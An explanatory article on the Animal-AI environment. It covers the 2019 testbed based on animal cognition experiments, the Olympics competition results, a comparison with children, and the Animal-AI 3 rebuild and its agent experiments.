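# The Animal-AI Environment: from the 2019 Testbed to Animal-AI 3

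## Why animal experiments were turned into a test for AI, and how the 2019 software worked

Animal-AI is free, open-source software in which an agent moves around a small simulated arena looking for food. The tasks copy laboratory experiments on animals, and the agent can be a trained neural network, a hand-written program or a person at a keyboard. The first version came out in 2019 together with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. According to the Animal-AI documentation, the project began inside the Kinds of Intelligence programme of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as joint work between Lucy Cheke and Marta Halina at Cambridge and Matthew Crosby and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València joined later. The team wanted a single platform on which researchers could give animals, humans and AI systems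 the same tasks and compare where each succeeds and fails.

### The two fields behind it

Comparative cognition studies the mental abilities of different species through controlled experiments. Animals can't explain what they are doing, so researchers must rely on behaviour, which can make an animal seem more or less capable than it is. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives a well-known example of each error. Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, but his owner was unconsciously signalling the right answers. Dogs were underestimated in tests of object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and the researchers concluded that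 they lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container was distracting the dogs, and other tests now suggest that they do have the ability.

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. One run from start to finish is called an episode. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), the algorithm discussed below, is a common choice that learns which actions to take without building a model of the world.

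By 2019 this kind of training had produced agents that beat people at Go, many Atari games and StarCraft II. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) objected to how researchers tested these agents, not to the results. Researchers tested them on the levels they had trained on or on very similar ones, where an agent can do very well by learning the regularities of one game. Its score is then weak evidence that it has any grasp of how things in the game behave. Some newer benchmarks, such as the platform game CoinRun, tested agents on unseen levels, but Beyret and colleagues thought the gap between training and test was often still small. They also complained that researchers usually retrained the algorithm for each game, so no single agent had to play them all, and that benchmark designers avoided tasks that looked like toys, even ones that AI could not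 do.

*The Animal AI Olympics*, a short 2019 piece by Crosby, Beyret and Halina, uses AlphaZero as its example. The algorithm can learn a range of board games to a better-than-human level, but it cannot play a new game without extensive retraining. Often the new game doesn't even fit its inputs. "It just fails to behave," Crosby told IEEE Spectrum about AI systems in new surroundings.

According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, animal researchers usually train an animal on an apparatus until it succeeds, then change something so that an animal that merely repeats what worked before will fail. In the interview, Crosby gives an example with upturned cups. The experimenter repeatedly puts food under cup A, then takes it out in full view of the animal and puts it under cup B. Chimpanzees go straight to cup B, but many other animals go back to cup A.

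Beyret and colleagues give three rules for an experiment of this type:

1. The animal already has the basic abilities that the task takes for granted: it can move, tell shapes and colours apart, and wants the food.
2. Beyond those basics, it needs the skill under study in order to succeed.
3. The experimenter has removed, or controlled for, every other way of succeeding.

The eight-arm radial maze shows why the rules are needed. Eight arms extend from a centre, with food at the end of each, and a rat with good spatial memory does not return to an arm it has already emptied. If the rat can smell where it has been, the maze no longer measures memory. Fixed routines are a subtler problem. Fish in a maze without landmarks may enter every third arm, and so find all the food without remembering any places.

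Rule 1 does not carry over to software, because an untrained network cannot get around an obstacle or push a box and does not seek food. The organisers therefore released a "playground" with the same objects as the tests, where developers could give their agents the skills and motivation that an animal already has when it enters the laboratory.

### Crosby's case for a test without words

The most ambitious argument for the project came from Crosby, whom the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence now lists as Matthew McGill, a senior research scientist at DeepMind. His 2020 paper in *Minds and Machines* starts from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass as human in typed conversation. Crosby accepted replacing a vague question with a test, so long as everyone treats the test as a rough marker that will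 sometimes be wrong, but he thought Turing had chosen a poor test.

A good marker, on his account, has five qualities. It requires abilities relevant to thinking, it covers many of them, known thinkers can pass it, its contents are unpredictable so that nobody can build a machine around the answers, and it gives researchers something to work on next. The imitation game meets these criteria unevenly. Its relevance and breadth depend on how good the judges' questions are, and its bar of average human performance rules out about half of humanity and every animal. Once it became a target, people built programs to fool judges. Animal experiments come in many kinds and range from trivial to very hard, and at least some animals pass them. An organiser can also keep the exact tasks secret.

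Crosby granted that some thoughts need language, but he argued that a machine that could think only about its physical surroundings would still be thinking, which is enough to answer yes to Turing's question. He imagined a single agent that worked from raw images and, in situations it had never met, could find its way round transparent obstacles, remember a room after the lights went out and pick the right tool for a job. He thought it would be hard to say that such an agent could not think.

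Human language probably rests on a physical understanding of the world, and seventy years of top-down work had produced no thinking machines. Crosby therefore proposed working from the bottom up, starting with physical understanding.

The bet is the weak part because it depends on the view that thought grows out of sensing and acting, which Crosby openly assumed and did not defend. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the strong form of that view. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and sees no obstacle to its doing arithmetic, proving that there are infinitely many primes, judging that it exists or guessing at the causes of its own thoughts. Evidence from human psychology supports the claim that *some* thinking depends on the body or the senses, but the claim that all thinking does is much harder to support. Chalmers accepts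 that a pure thinker could not fully grasp redness or walking, and perhaps not space as we perceive it. Animal-AI tests reasoning about space and movement, so his argument does not weaken it as a test of physical reasoning, but it does undercut the idea that a thinking machine has to begin with space and movement.

Experimental results have challenged the bet more than philosophical arguments have. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. Without a persona, the figure was 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026). The article also quotes Bergen saying that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, which is close to Crosby's own criticism of it.

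The robot results fit Crosby's argument less well, because systems that began with text have moved on to physical tasks, the reverse of the order he recommended. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model was allowed five practice episodes per task and was then scored in rooms it had not seen, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot's body, but that they mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves.

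The 2020 argument has turned out to be a poor forecast of how thinking machines would arrive. A more modest version still seems right: good conversation is weak evidence that a system can find food behind a wall, so that ability should be tested directly. People still argue for borrowing methods from animal experiments, and *Just aware enough* (2026) mentions the Animal-AI Olympics among the examples.

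### The arena, the agent and the objects

The 2019 software runs on Unity, a commercial game engine, which supplies gravity, friction and collisions. The arena is a square of 40 by 40 units with a tiled floor and a wooden fence on each side. One unit corresponds to a metre.

The agent is a sphere of diameter 1, though it was a cube in the earliest releases, according to the change log of the Animal-AI Olympics code. It has no limbs and cannot jump or grasp anything, but it can roll up a slope and push things by moving into them. Beyret and colleagues kept the body this simple partly so that agents would not fail just because a complicated body was hard to control. But an animal experiment that involves pulling or lifting has to be changed to one that involves pushing.

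At each step the agent chooses one of three movements (forward, backward or none) and one of three rotations (right, left or none), giving nine possible actions. Each rotation turns it by 6 degrees. The agent then receives a square colour image from a single forward-facing camera and its own speed along three axes. Users can set the image size anywhere from 4 by 4 to 512 by 512 pixels, but the competition fixed it at 84 by 84. The objects aren't labelled, so the agent has to work out from the pixels that a patch of green is food and that a patch of grey might be hiding food.

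Everything else in the arena belongs to one of seven classes.

| Class | Variants | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ramps | any colour | the agent can climb them |
| Walls | opaque or transparent | block the way; opaque ones also block the view |
| Cylinders | opaque or transparent | tunnels that the agent can pass through |
| Spheres | green, gold, red | food (green, gold) or something to avoid (red) |
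| Ground zones | orange "hot", red "death" | cost reward when the agent touches them |
| Boxes | light (mass 1), heavy (mass 2) | the agent can push them |
| U- and L-shaped objects | all of mass 3 | the agent can push them and use them as tools |

Touching a green or red sphere ends the episode. Gold spheres end it only when the agent has collected the last of them and there is no green one in the arena. A death zone, which represents the traps and holes of animal experiments, also ends the episode. A hot zone resembles an electrified floor and reduces the agent's reward for as long as the agent stays on it, without ending the episode. Spheres can start out rolling. The experimenter can also switch off the lights, and the agent then receives a black image until they come back on.

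The experimenter describes all this in a configuration file, a short YAML text file. It gives the time limit and the light schedule, then lists the objects with their positions, sizes, rotations and colours. The software randomises any value that is set to -1 or left out, so a few lines can generate any number of similar arenas. According to Animal-AI's *Arena Configuration Files*, the software places objects in the order listed and never lets two overlap. If a randomised object doesn't fit, the software tries up to 20 times to place it and then leaves it out, so in a crowded arena the objects at the bottom of the list are the most likely to be missing.

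Developers could load a new file between episodes, and the organisers did not restrict what developers trained with. The usual approach in the competition was to scatter objects at random and add more as the agent improved, an easy-to-hard sequence called a curriculum.

### How the reward works

Every step costs the agent 1/T, where T is the time limit in steps. A green or gold sphere pays its own diameter, between 1 and 5, and a red one costs its diameter. If the agent reaches a single piece of food of diameter *d* at step *n*, its total for the episode is

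*d* − *n*/T.

The simplest file in the paper's maze curriculum has a limit of 250 steps, one wall and a green sphere of size 2. An agent that reaches the sphere at step 100 earns 2 − 100/250 = 1.6. It would earn 1 if it reached the sphere on the last step, and −1 if it never reached it. Setting the step limit, T, to 0 removes both the time limit and the penalty per step.

The time penalty adds up to at most 1 over a whole episode, so it can never outweigh one extra unit of food. A sphere of size 3 reached at the last step still gives a net reward of 2, slightly more than a sphere of size 2 reached at any earlier step. This helps in tests of preference, where the experimenter needs a clear right answer. Death zones subtract 1 on top of the time penalty so far, so rolling into one is always worse than standing still until time runs out.

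### Two agents in four mazes

Beyret and colleagues used mazes to show why an agent's training environment matters. They trained two agents with PPO, using identical settings. One practised only on randomly generated 2 × 2 mazes. The other practised on arenas with randomly placed walls and never saw a maze during training. It began with one wall and worked up to fourteen, moving to the next level whenever it reached 85% success over 600 episodes. They then tested the best agent from each kind of training on four types of maze. The table gives success rates, with average reward (at most 2) in brackets.

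| Test | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 maze | 99% (1.82) | 64% (0.70) |
| 3 × 3 maze | 78% (1.18) | 70% (0.92) |
| Scrambled maze | 55% (0.51) | 53% (0.40) |
| Circular maze | 41% (0.12) | 39% (0.03) |

The agent that scored 99% on the first test failed more than half the time in a circular maze, so most of what it had learned was about 2 × 2 mazes. On an ordinary benchmark, the 99% would have been the main result, and maze navigation would have seemed solved. The agent trained on random walls lost only 25 points between its first and last tests, compared with 58 for the other agent, but it never scored higher than the other agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a high score on familiar tasks can hide a narrow skill, but poor evidence that varied training produces a better navigator. Because the experiment compared only one selected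 agent from each kind of training, the two-point gaps at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of a difference.

The two agents in the first row used the same algorithm and settings but finished 35 points apart, purely because of what they had practised on. A score therefore reflects both the algorithm and the training curriculum. If one team trains with PPO on its own curriculum and outscores a team using a rival algorithm on a different curriculum, nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the curriculum made the difference. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by giving everyone the same training environment. Animal-AI leaves training open on purpose, because finding out which experiences teach transferable skills is part of the research.

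Comparative psychologists face the same difficulty with an animal's upbringing and earlier training, and Beyret and colleagues borrowed their remedies. They asked anyone who uses the tests to disclose how they trained their agents. They also made the battery large, with 300 tasks, or 900 counting three variants of each, because an agent may pass a handful of tasks by luck or narrow practice but is much less likely to get through a large battery that way.

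## The 900 tasks, and how competition agents and children scored on them

The organisers called their battery of 300 tasks the Testbed. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* that each task has three variants, which differ only in small ways, such as where the agent starts. Each of the 900 configuration files lays out the arena and sets a pass mark, the total reward the agent has to beat by the end of the episode. To pass, an agent usually has to collect all the food that can be collected in the time, so in a radial maze with six arms, an agent that empties only five fails.

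In a laboratory, the experimenter can end a trial as soon as the animal has chosen one of two dishes. Nobody can step in during an Animal-AI episode, so the organisers used blue platforms to make the choice final. The agent starts on top of a platform, can roll off towards either piece of food, and cannot get back up to switch to the other piece.

### Ten levels and twelve task types

Two groupings of the same 900 files are in use, and they are easy to confuse. The competition used ten levels of 30 tasks each, ordered by expected difficulty. For their 2020 analysis, Crosby and colleagues sorted the files into twelve task types of 27 to 162 files each.

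| Competition level | What the arena contains | Main task types in the 2020 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | food and red spheres, no obstacles | introductory |
| 2. Preferences | a choice between visible rewards | Y-mazes, delayed gratification |
| 3. Static obstacles | food behind or inside walls, ramps and tunnels | detour tasks |
| 4. Avoidance | food near zones that cost reward | Y-mazes |
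| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | food out of sight or resting on other objects | radial mazes, spatial elimination, support and gravity |
| 6. Generalisation | earlier tasks in new colours | weak generalisation |
| 7. Internal modelling | earlier tasks with the lights going off | internal models |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | food that moves out of sight | object permanence |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | a choice between amounts of food | numerosity |
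| 10. Causal reasoning | food that the agent can reach only by moving something else | tool use |

The task types match the levels only loosely. The "tool use" type has 126 files and level 10 has only 90, so the type must include tasks from other levels, and its scores can't be treated as level 10 scores.

### Three tasks, and how to pass them without the skill

In a detour task, the food is behind a barrier or, in the cylinder version, inside a transparent tube open at the sides. The agent can see the food straight ahead but has to move away from it to reach it, and passing is meant to show that the agent can resist going straight to it. But an agent that has only learned to turn whenever it gets stuck will eventually get round the end of a short wall and pass too.

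Changing the layout can reveal such habits. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, looked at two detour tasks with the same Y-shaped fence. The competition winner, an agent called Trrrrr, did well when the food was inside the Y, but very badly when the agent started inside the Y and the food was at the point. An agent that understood detours should do equally well from either side of the fence.

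In a delayed gratification task, a green sphere is within easy reach, while a gold one is out of reach but rolling down a rail or ramp towards the agent. Touching the green sphere ends the episode. If both spheres have size 1, an agent that goes straight for the green one earns a little less than 1, while an agent that waits for the gold one and then takes the green one earns 2, minus a time penalty of at most 1. The task is meant to show self-control and some grasp of where the rolling sphere will end up. An agent could also pass because it was slow to notice the green sphere, or because its training had taught it to chase gold first.

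Voudouris and colleagues found that ironbar, the competition's runner-up, succeeded on a delayed gratification task with the lights on but failed one in which the lights went out. Trrrrr did the opposite. They suspected that neither agent could delay gratification and that something in each layout happened to suit one of them.

The trap tube comes from experiments in which an ape has to move food along a tube without letting it drop into a trap. *The Animal-AI Environment: A Virtual Laboratory* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a Testbed version in which the agent can push either of two blocks. Only the right-hand block would knock the food into a death zone. Success is supposed to mean that the agent can foresee what a push will do.

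An agent that can push has an even chance of picking the right one of two blocks. If it guessed independently on each of three variants, it would succeed on all three only one time in eight. An agent that always pushes the left block would do much better unless the variants move the trap to the other side. Animal researchers add controls, such as a trap that no longer works, which they expect a subject that understands traps to ignore. These controls can also mislead. Voudouris and colleagues cite work in which some adults avoided a harmless trap on top of a tube, although they obviously knew that things do not fall upwards.

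### What the competitors knew and what the winner did

About 60 teams worked on their agents for four months. According to *Animal olympics results*, a page by GoodAI, a company that supported the competition, the teams were given category names and brief descriptions, but not the tasks. They could submit an agent to a test server with 300 representative problems, which returned one score per category. A team could learn something from repeated submissions, but not what any single task looked like.

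Denys Makoviichuk won the competition with an agent called Trrrrr. He trained it with PPO, and its network fed the processed image into an LSTM, which gave the agent a memory by carrying information from one step to the next. Makoviichuk designed the training arenas by hand and left some values random. He trained the agent, watched it on his own test set, changed the arenas or rewards to fix the problems he saw, and trained it again. According to Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, the agent trained for 70 million steps, compared with 20 million for ironbar.

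Among other changes, Makoviichuk added a small extra reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. It is not clear that this helped. In the sample of tasks that Voudouris and colleagues examined, Trrrrr failed two ramp tasks that ironbar passed. On another task, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for food that had dropped into a hole.

### The scores

Crosby and colleagues compared the entrants with a baseline, a short hand-written program that adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the image and steers towards food and away from danger. The program does not learn or use memory. The table gives the percentage of files passed for eight of the twelve types.

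| Task type | Files | Baseline | Best entrant | Mean entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Detour tasks | 45 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

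The "best" column gives the top score by any entrant on each task type, so it does not describe a single agent. The "mean" column covers only entrants whose total beat the baseline's, so it overstates how well entrants did overall.

The best entrant passed 61 of the 69 Y-maze files, but this is less impressive given that a baseline program that only steers towards food colours passed 50. The detour and object permanence scores are much lower but more informative, because a program that reacts only to visible food passed none of those files. The best entrants passed 14 detour files and 23 object permanence files, so they must have done more than react to visible food. That could be real skill or a habit that happened to work, and Crosby and colleagues lean towards habit. Outside the introductory tasks and the mazes, even the best agents did not reliably pass all the variants of a task.

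The best numerosity score was 50%, which an agent would get by choosing at random between two piles of food, so it is not evidence of counting. On tool use, the best entrant passed 12 of 126 files.

The average entrant fell furthest below the baseline on support and gravity, passing about 8 of the 27 files while the baseline passed 11. In these tasks the food rests on something or falls, and the agent has to work out where it can be reached. The average was also slightly below the baseline on numerosity and delayed gratification. Crosby and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. The likely reason is that their developers had trained them mostly with food on the ground. The baseline avoided this problem because it adds up colour over the whole height of the image.

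The first rule for animal experiments, that subjects must have the basic abilities a task requires, did not hold here. Unlike a monkey, which recognises a grape on a shelf, many of these agents did not recognise food when they saw it, so their low scores are very weak evidence about whether they understood gravity.

### Were the best agents good at everything?

Crosby and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent succeeded across the categories or mainly in a few. They left out the introductory tasks and calculated the mean *m* and standard deviation of each entrant's category scores. If two agents had the same mean, they counted the one with the smaller standard deviation as more general.

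The largest possible spread belongs to a complete specialist, which passes everything in a share *m* of the categories and nothing in the rest. Its standard deviation is

√(*m*(1 − *m*)).

The baseline's scores on the eleven remaining types average about 23%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A complete specialist with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 42 points. Crosby and colleagues also drew a lower line, for an agent whose scores follow a uniform distribution, and called agents below it general. Only Trrrrr and ironbar were below it, so the two best agents also had the most even scores for their level of performance.

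The method doesn't account for how hard the categories are. It classes an agent that passes every easy category and fails every hard one as a specialist, although a broadly capable but limited player would score the same way. Voudouris and colleagues interpreted this pattern in the opposite way, arguing that scores falling as the levels get harder are a sign of *general* ability, and that scores unrelated to difficulty suggest a collection of separate tricks. Their interpretation seems better when the difficulty ranking is sound. But they describe the order of the levels as "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric", so an agent's scores may not follow it simply because different things are hard for that agent.

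### Children on forty of the tasks

In 2019 Beyret and colleagues wrote that human performance on the tests was "close to 100%", but they did not say how they measured it. Voudouris and colleagues thought it was an untested assumption that people find the tasks easy, since a task that is trivial with real hands and objects could become difficult on a screen. They therefore turned 40 of the tasks into a browser game for children aged 6 to 10, choosing four tasks at random from each level and one variant of each.

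The children played at home, using the arrow keys. They watched a two-minute video, practised in tutorial rounds for as long as they wanted and then went through the levels in order. Fifty-nine of them finished all 40 tasks. Voudouris and colleagues removed seven who did too badly on level 1, where a browser crash may have caused some of the failures, and analysed the other 52. The same filter, together with missing data, reduced the competition agents from 61 to 30, so the children were compared with the better half of the agents.

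A player's score on each task was the share of the available points they collected. Children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. Trrrrr and ironbar, with about 0.49 each, did better than roughly a fifth of the children.

Agents and children did not differ significantly on levels 1 and 2, which tested collecting food in the open and choosing between visible rewards. The children scored higher on all the other levels, and the gap was widest on static obstacles. Pairing each of the 30 agents with each of the 52 children gives 1,560 pairs. The agent scored higher in about 52 of these pairs on static obstacles and in about 73 on object permanence.

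The children and the agents each had advantages. The children got twice as much time per task, because people react more slowly than programs. They could also keep learning as they played, and a parent may have helped them. The agents had practised for millions of steps and received their speed as exact numbers, which the children had to read off a display.

Extra time cannot explain the result on obstacles, at least for the two best agents. When food was behind a transparent block, both drove into the block and kept pushing forwards, so more time would not have helped. The agents also did far worse on a simple task of driving to food when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours. Ironbar did poorly on all four tasks in level 6, while Trrrrr managed two of them.

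Children also struggled, with an average score below the average pass mark and poor results on counting, delayed gratification and tool use. Both top agents beat the average child at steering a zigzag course around death zones and on two tasks in which the lights went out. They also passed two radial mazes on which the average child scored at about the pass mark.

The most informative failures were on two string-pulling tasks, in which the player has to use a block as a hook to drag food out of a death zone. Voudouris and colleagues point out that human infants can solve a real horizontal string-pulling task at around 42 weeks. A nine-year-old who fails the software version has surely not lost that ability. The software has no pulling action, so the player has to reverse into one end of the block or turn away from the food and push, and the block is too big to see all at once. Poor scores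 on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that a child or an agent lacks causal reasoning.

Skill with games seems to have mattered more than age. A cluster analysis sorted the children into two loose groups that matched how often they played joystick games, not their ages. The main test found no significant difference between age groups, but some groups were very small (only seven children were six). The published averages and standard deviations are identical for six- and eight-year-olds, and again for seven- and ten-year-olds, which looks like a copying error.

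The study supports a weaker version of the 2019 claim. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so no task was impossible for a person. The 2019 figure of "close to 100%" was wrong for children of this age playing in a browser, and the study did not test adults.

### The cost of publishing the tasks

After the competition, the organisers put all 900 tasks online, where anyone could play them or train on them. Crosby and colleagues acknowledged that the tests had lost their "hidden" factor and wrote that they were adding a new set of hidden tasks with unseen variations.

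That hidden set of tasks seems never to have appeared. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues list several large collections of tasks in their paper on Animal-AI 3, the rebuilt software, but mention no hidden one. They call the original tasks "(initially) held-out", and trained their new agents on one variant of each of the 300 tasks before testing the agents on all 900 variants.

Developers could be left to choose their own training while the tasks were secret. What they trained on mattered less, because nobody could train specifically for a task, such as the trap tube, that they had not seen. Once the tasks were public, a high score could come from a skill or from practice on the tasks themselves, so Beyret and colleagues had said that disclosing the training would matter even more after publication. But the competition had not required entrants to share their training arenas or the details of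 their networks. Voudouris and colleagues had to work without this information, and warned that the agents' poor results might not hold for deep reinforcement learning in general.

The configuration files are plain text on the public internet, so a language model's training data may include them, even if nobody intended it. A later agent's score can therefore differ from a 2019 score for reasons unrelated to ability, even when the 900 tasks are the same.

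## Rebuilding the software as Animal-AI 3

The software that runs the 900 tasks has also changed since the 2019 competition. Agents now accelerate and stop faster, may receive different information about the arena, and push U-shaped blocks that are half as heavy. These changes came with a gradual rebuild that the developers call Animal-AI 3.

### The versions and their confusing numbers

According to Animal-AI's timeline, version 1.0 came out on 1 July 2019, a day after the competition opened. The rebuild began in 2021. *Animal-AI 3*, the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for the project's old code repository, shows that Crosby created the repository that May. The first job was to move the environment to a newer release of ML-Agents, the toolkit that connects a Unity game to training code written in Python.

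| Date | Version | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| from May 2021 | 2.1 and 2.2 | raycasts, a health bar, hot and death zones with height |
| by April 2022 | 3.0 and 3.0.1 | dispensers, sign boards, new kinds of reward, a freeze at the start |
| from early 2023 | 3.0.2 to 3.1.4 | a button that releases food, pass and fail notices for human players |
| March 2024 | 4.0.0 | grey decoy spheres with no reward |
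| August 2024 | 4.1.0 | automatic data logs, zones that record when the agent enters |
| October 2024 | 4.2.0 | custom colours for nearly all objects, a hollow box |
| 2026 | 4.4.0 | several agents in one arena |

The name "Animal-AI 3" doesn't reliably identify which software somebody used. The name was already used in the old repository for version 3.0.1, whose download files date from April 2022. In the timeline, however, development of Animal-AI 3 starts in February 2023, when Lucy Cheke, Konstantinos Voudouris and the software engineer Ibrahim Alhas took over at Cambridge. They moved the project to their own repository, and the old one was last updated in April 2023.

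In December 2023 the team posted a paper about the rebuilt software, *Animal-AI 3* (Voudouris, Cheke and colleagues, 2023), in which they promised an "Animal-AI 4" for winter 2024. The developers released build 4.0.0 well before then, without most of the promised features, and in Animal-AI's *Releases* they describe it as a foundation for a stable version 5.0.0. The revised paper, by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, came out in *Behavior Research Methods* in February 2025 with no version number in its title.

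The Python package that controls the environment has its own version numbers. According to Animal-AI's package page, package 6.2.0 downloads build 4.4.0 by default. Anyone who reports a score should give both numbers, because "Animal-AI 3" could refer to several builds with different objects and bugs.

Development continued in 2026, mostly in the Python code. DepScope's *animalai*, an automated report on the package, listed version 6.1.1 on 10 April 2026, so version 6.2.0 came out later. The same report counted one maintainer and 24 downloads a week. The main repository was less active. Good First Issue's *Kinds-of-Intelligence-CFI/animal-ai*, a listing from December 2025, gives the repository's last update as 4 October 2025. The team also maintains its own copy of Unity's Python interface, and version 6.1.0 of the package added a prototype for connecting language models.

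### What an experimenter can now build

In many animal experiments, the subject has to watch something happen before it is allowed to act. In the 2019 version, the agent could move from the first step. In Animal-AI 3, an experimenter can freeze the agent for a chosen number of steps, during which other objects keep moving and the time penalty does not apply. In one object permanence task, the frozen agent faces a blue wall while a green sphere drops behind the wall. When the freeze ends, the agent has to look for food it can no longer see.

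Some rewards now change over time. A ripening sphere gains value and a decaying one loses it. Both stay the same size, and markings on the surface show how far the change has gone. Collecting one doesn't end the episode. Experimenters can therefore test whether an agent waits for food to improve, or takes perishable food first, without having to time a ball rolling down a ramp. Growing and shrinking spheres change in size as well as value.

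Food can also appear during an episode. A tree drops gold spheres after a delay, and two kinds of dispenser release them through a hatch. The most flexible addition is a button on a pillar. The experimenter sets the probability that a press produces a sphere, the mix of green, gold and red spheres, where they appear, and how long the button takes to reset. Setting the probability to 0.5, for example, lets an experimenter study how an agent learns from a button that produces a sphere only half the time.

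Sign boards show arrows, letters, shapes or grids of pixels. They have no value of their own, so an experimenter can pair a star with food and a cross with danger and test whether the agent learns the connections. In earlier versions food was always green or gold, and an agent could do well by chasing those colours. Experimenters can now give food custom colours, which should help them find out whether an agent has learned anything else.

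Raycasts are an alternative to the camera. The agent sends out an odd number of rays in a horizontal fan, and each ray returns the type of object it hit and the distance to it. An agent with rays doesn't have to learn what food looks like, so an experimenter can study its decisions separately from its visual recognition. But because the fan is horizontal, the rays miss food on top of a wall or at the bottom of a hole, which puts an agent with only rays at a disadvantage to one with a camera on tasks about support and gravity.

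Two tools make it easier to tell whether an agent has learned a skill or a habit. One generates variations of a configuration file, with random colours, lists of options and values that depend on earlier choices. An experimenter can make hundreds of versions of a task and check whether the score changes when, say, a wall is grey instead of blue. The other, new in version 4.1.0, writes the agent's observations and actions to a spreadsheet file as it plays. Animal-AI's release notes also describe "data zones", which act like invisible triggers and log the agent's arrival in a part of the arena. These records differ between an agent that heads straight for a hiding place and one that finds it by accident, even though their scores are similar.

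The rebuild also made human players' experience less like an agent's. A person sees a 1200 × 800 display and can switch to a view from behind the player or from above, while a trained agent gets only the first-person view. The experimenter can restrict the camera, and should do so when directly comparing people with agents, because a view from above reveals food hidden behind a wall.

### Teaching an agent to press a button

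An operant chamber, or Skinner box, is a cage in which an animal learns that pressing a lever brings food. The 2023 paper describes a simple version in Animal-AI. The agent starts near one side of the arena, with a button at the centre. Pressing the button makes food, a green sphere, appear at a fixed spot 18 units away, so the agent must then leave the button to reach it.

This is hard to learn by trial and error because pressing the button gives no reward by itself. Until the agent presses it, it never sees food in this arena, and its only reward signal is the points it loses as time passes. Even after pressing the button by chance, the agent has to find the sphere before time runs out, and the training algorithm then has to connect the reward with a press made many steps earlier.

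Animal trainers solve this by shaping, which means rewarding easier behaviour first and then harder behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues did the same with a five-stage curriculum. The early stages have no button, only green spheres at various distances, so the agent learns to go to food. The later stages introduce the button, first in a fixed position and then in random ones. When the agent reaches the full task, it therefore only has to learn to press the button.

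### The learning agents in foraging and the operant chamber

Voudouris and colleagues compared four kinds of agent in three experiments. The random agent picked one of the nine actions, repeated it for about five steps and picked again. The hand-coded agent steered towards any food its rays detected and turned left or right at random when it got stuck. Of the two learning agents, one used PPO and the other used Dreamer-v3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience simulated by that model.

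In the foraging experiment, a tree at the centre of the arena drops ten gold spheres and the agent tries to collect them all. The second experiment uses an operant chamber. The results changed a great deal between the two versions of the paper.

| Experiment | December 2023 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | hand-coded agent best; Dreamer-v3 and PPO similar, both above random | Dreamer-v3 and hand-coded agent similar; PPO below both but above random |
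| Operant chamber | Dreamer-v3 and PPO both close to the best possible score | Dreamer-v3 far above random; PPO no better than random |

The foraging result in the published version is plausible because the task requires little more than moving to visible food. The hand-coded agent already does this, so Dreamer-v3 had little room to do better.

In the operant chamber, Dreamer-v3 scored well above random even without the curriculum. The curriculum improved its score further, but the evidence for this is much weaker, with an adjusted p-value of 0.036, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither PPO agent differed significantly from random, with or without the curriculum. The hand-coded agent did not differ significantly either, after Voudouris and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A likely reason, which they had already given in 2023, is that rays detect the button but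 not which side of it to press.

The 2023 PPO agent also relied on rays, and its score was nearly perfect. It may have learned to bump its way around the button. Whatever the reason, PPO's score fell from near-perfect to chance between two versions of the same paper, which is too unstable for me to quote either result as a fact about PPO. The statistical tests don't resolve this, because they compare episodes played by particular trained agents. Running a thousand more episodes with the same agent wouldn't show how a fresh training run would turn out.

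### Would Dreamer-v3 have come 25th?

In the third experiment, Voudouris and colleagues ran the new agents on the Testbed and worked out where each would have placed in the 2019 competition. In a field of 64, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th, the hand-coded agent 27th, the random agent 60th and PPO 61st.

A leading algorithm of 2023 scored like a mid-table competitor from 2019, but under quite different conditions. The 2019 entrants had seen none of the test files, whereas Dreamer-v3 and PPO had trained on a third of them, and the rest were very similar. This training should have helped the new agents a lot.

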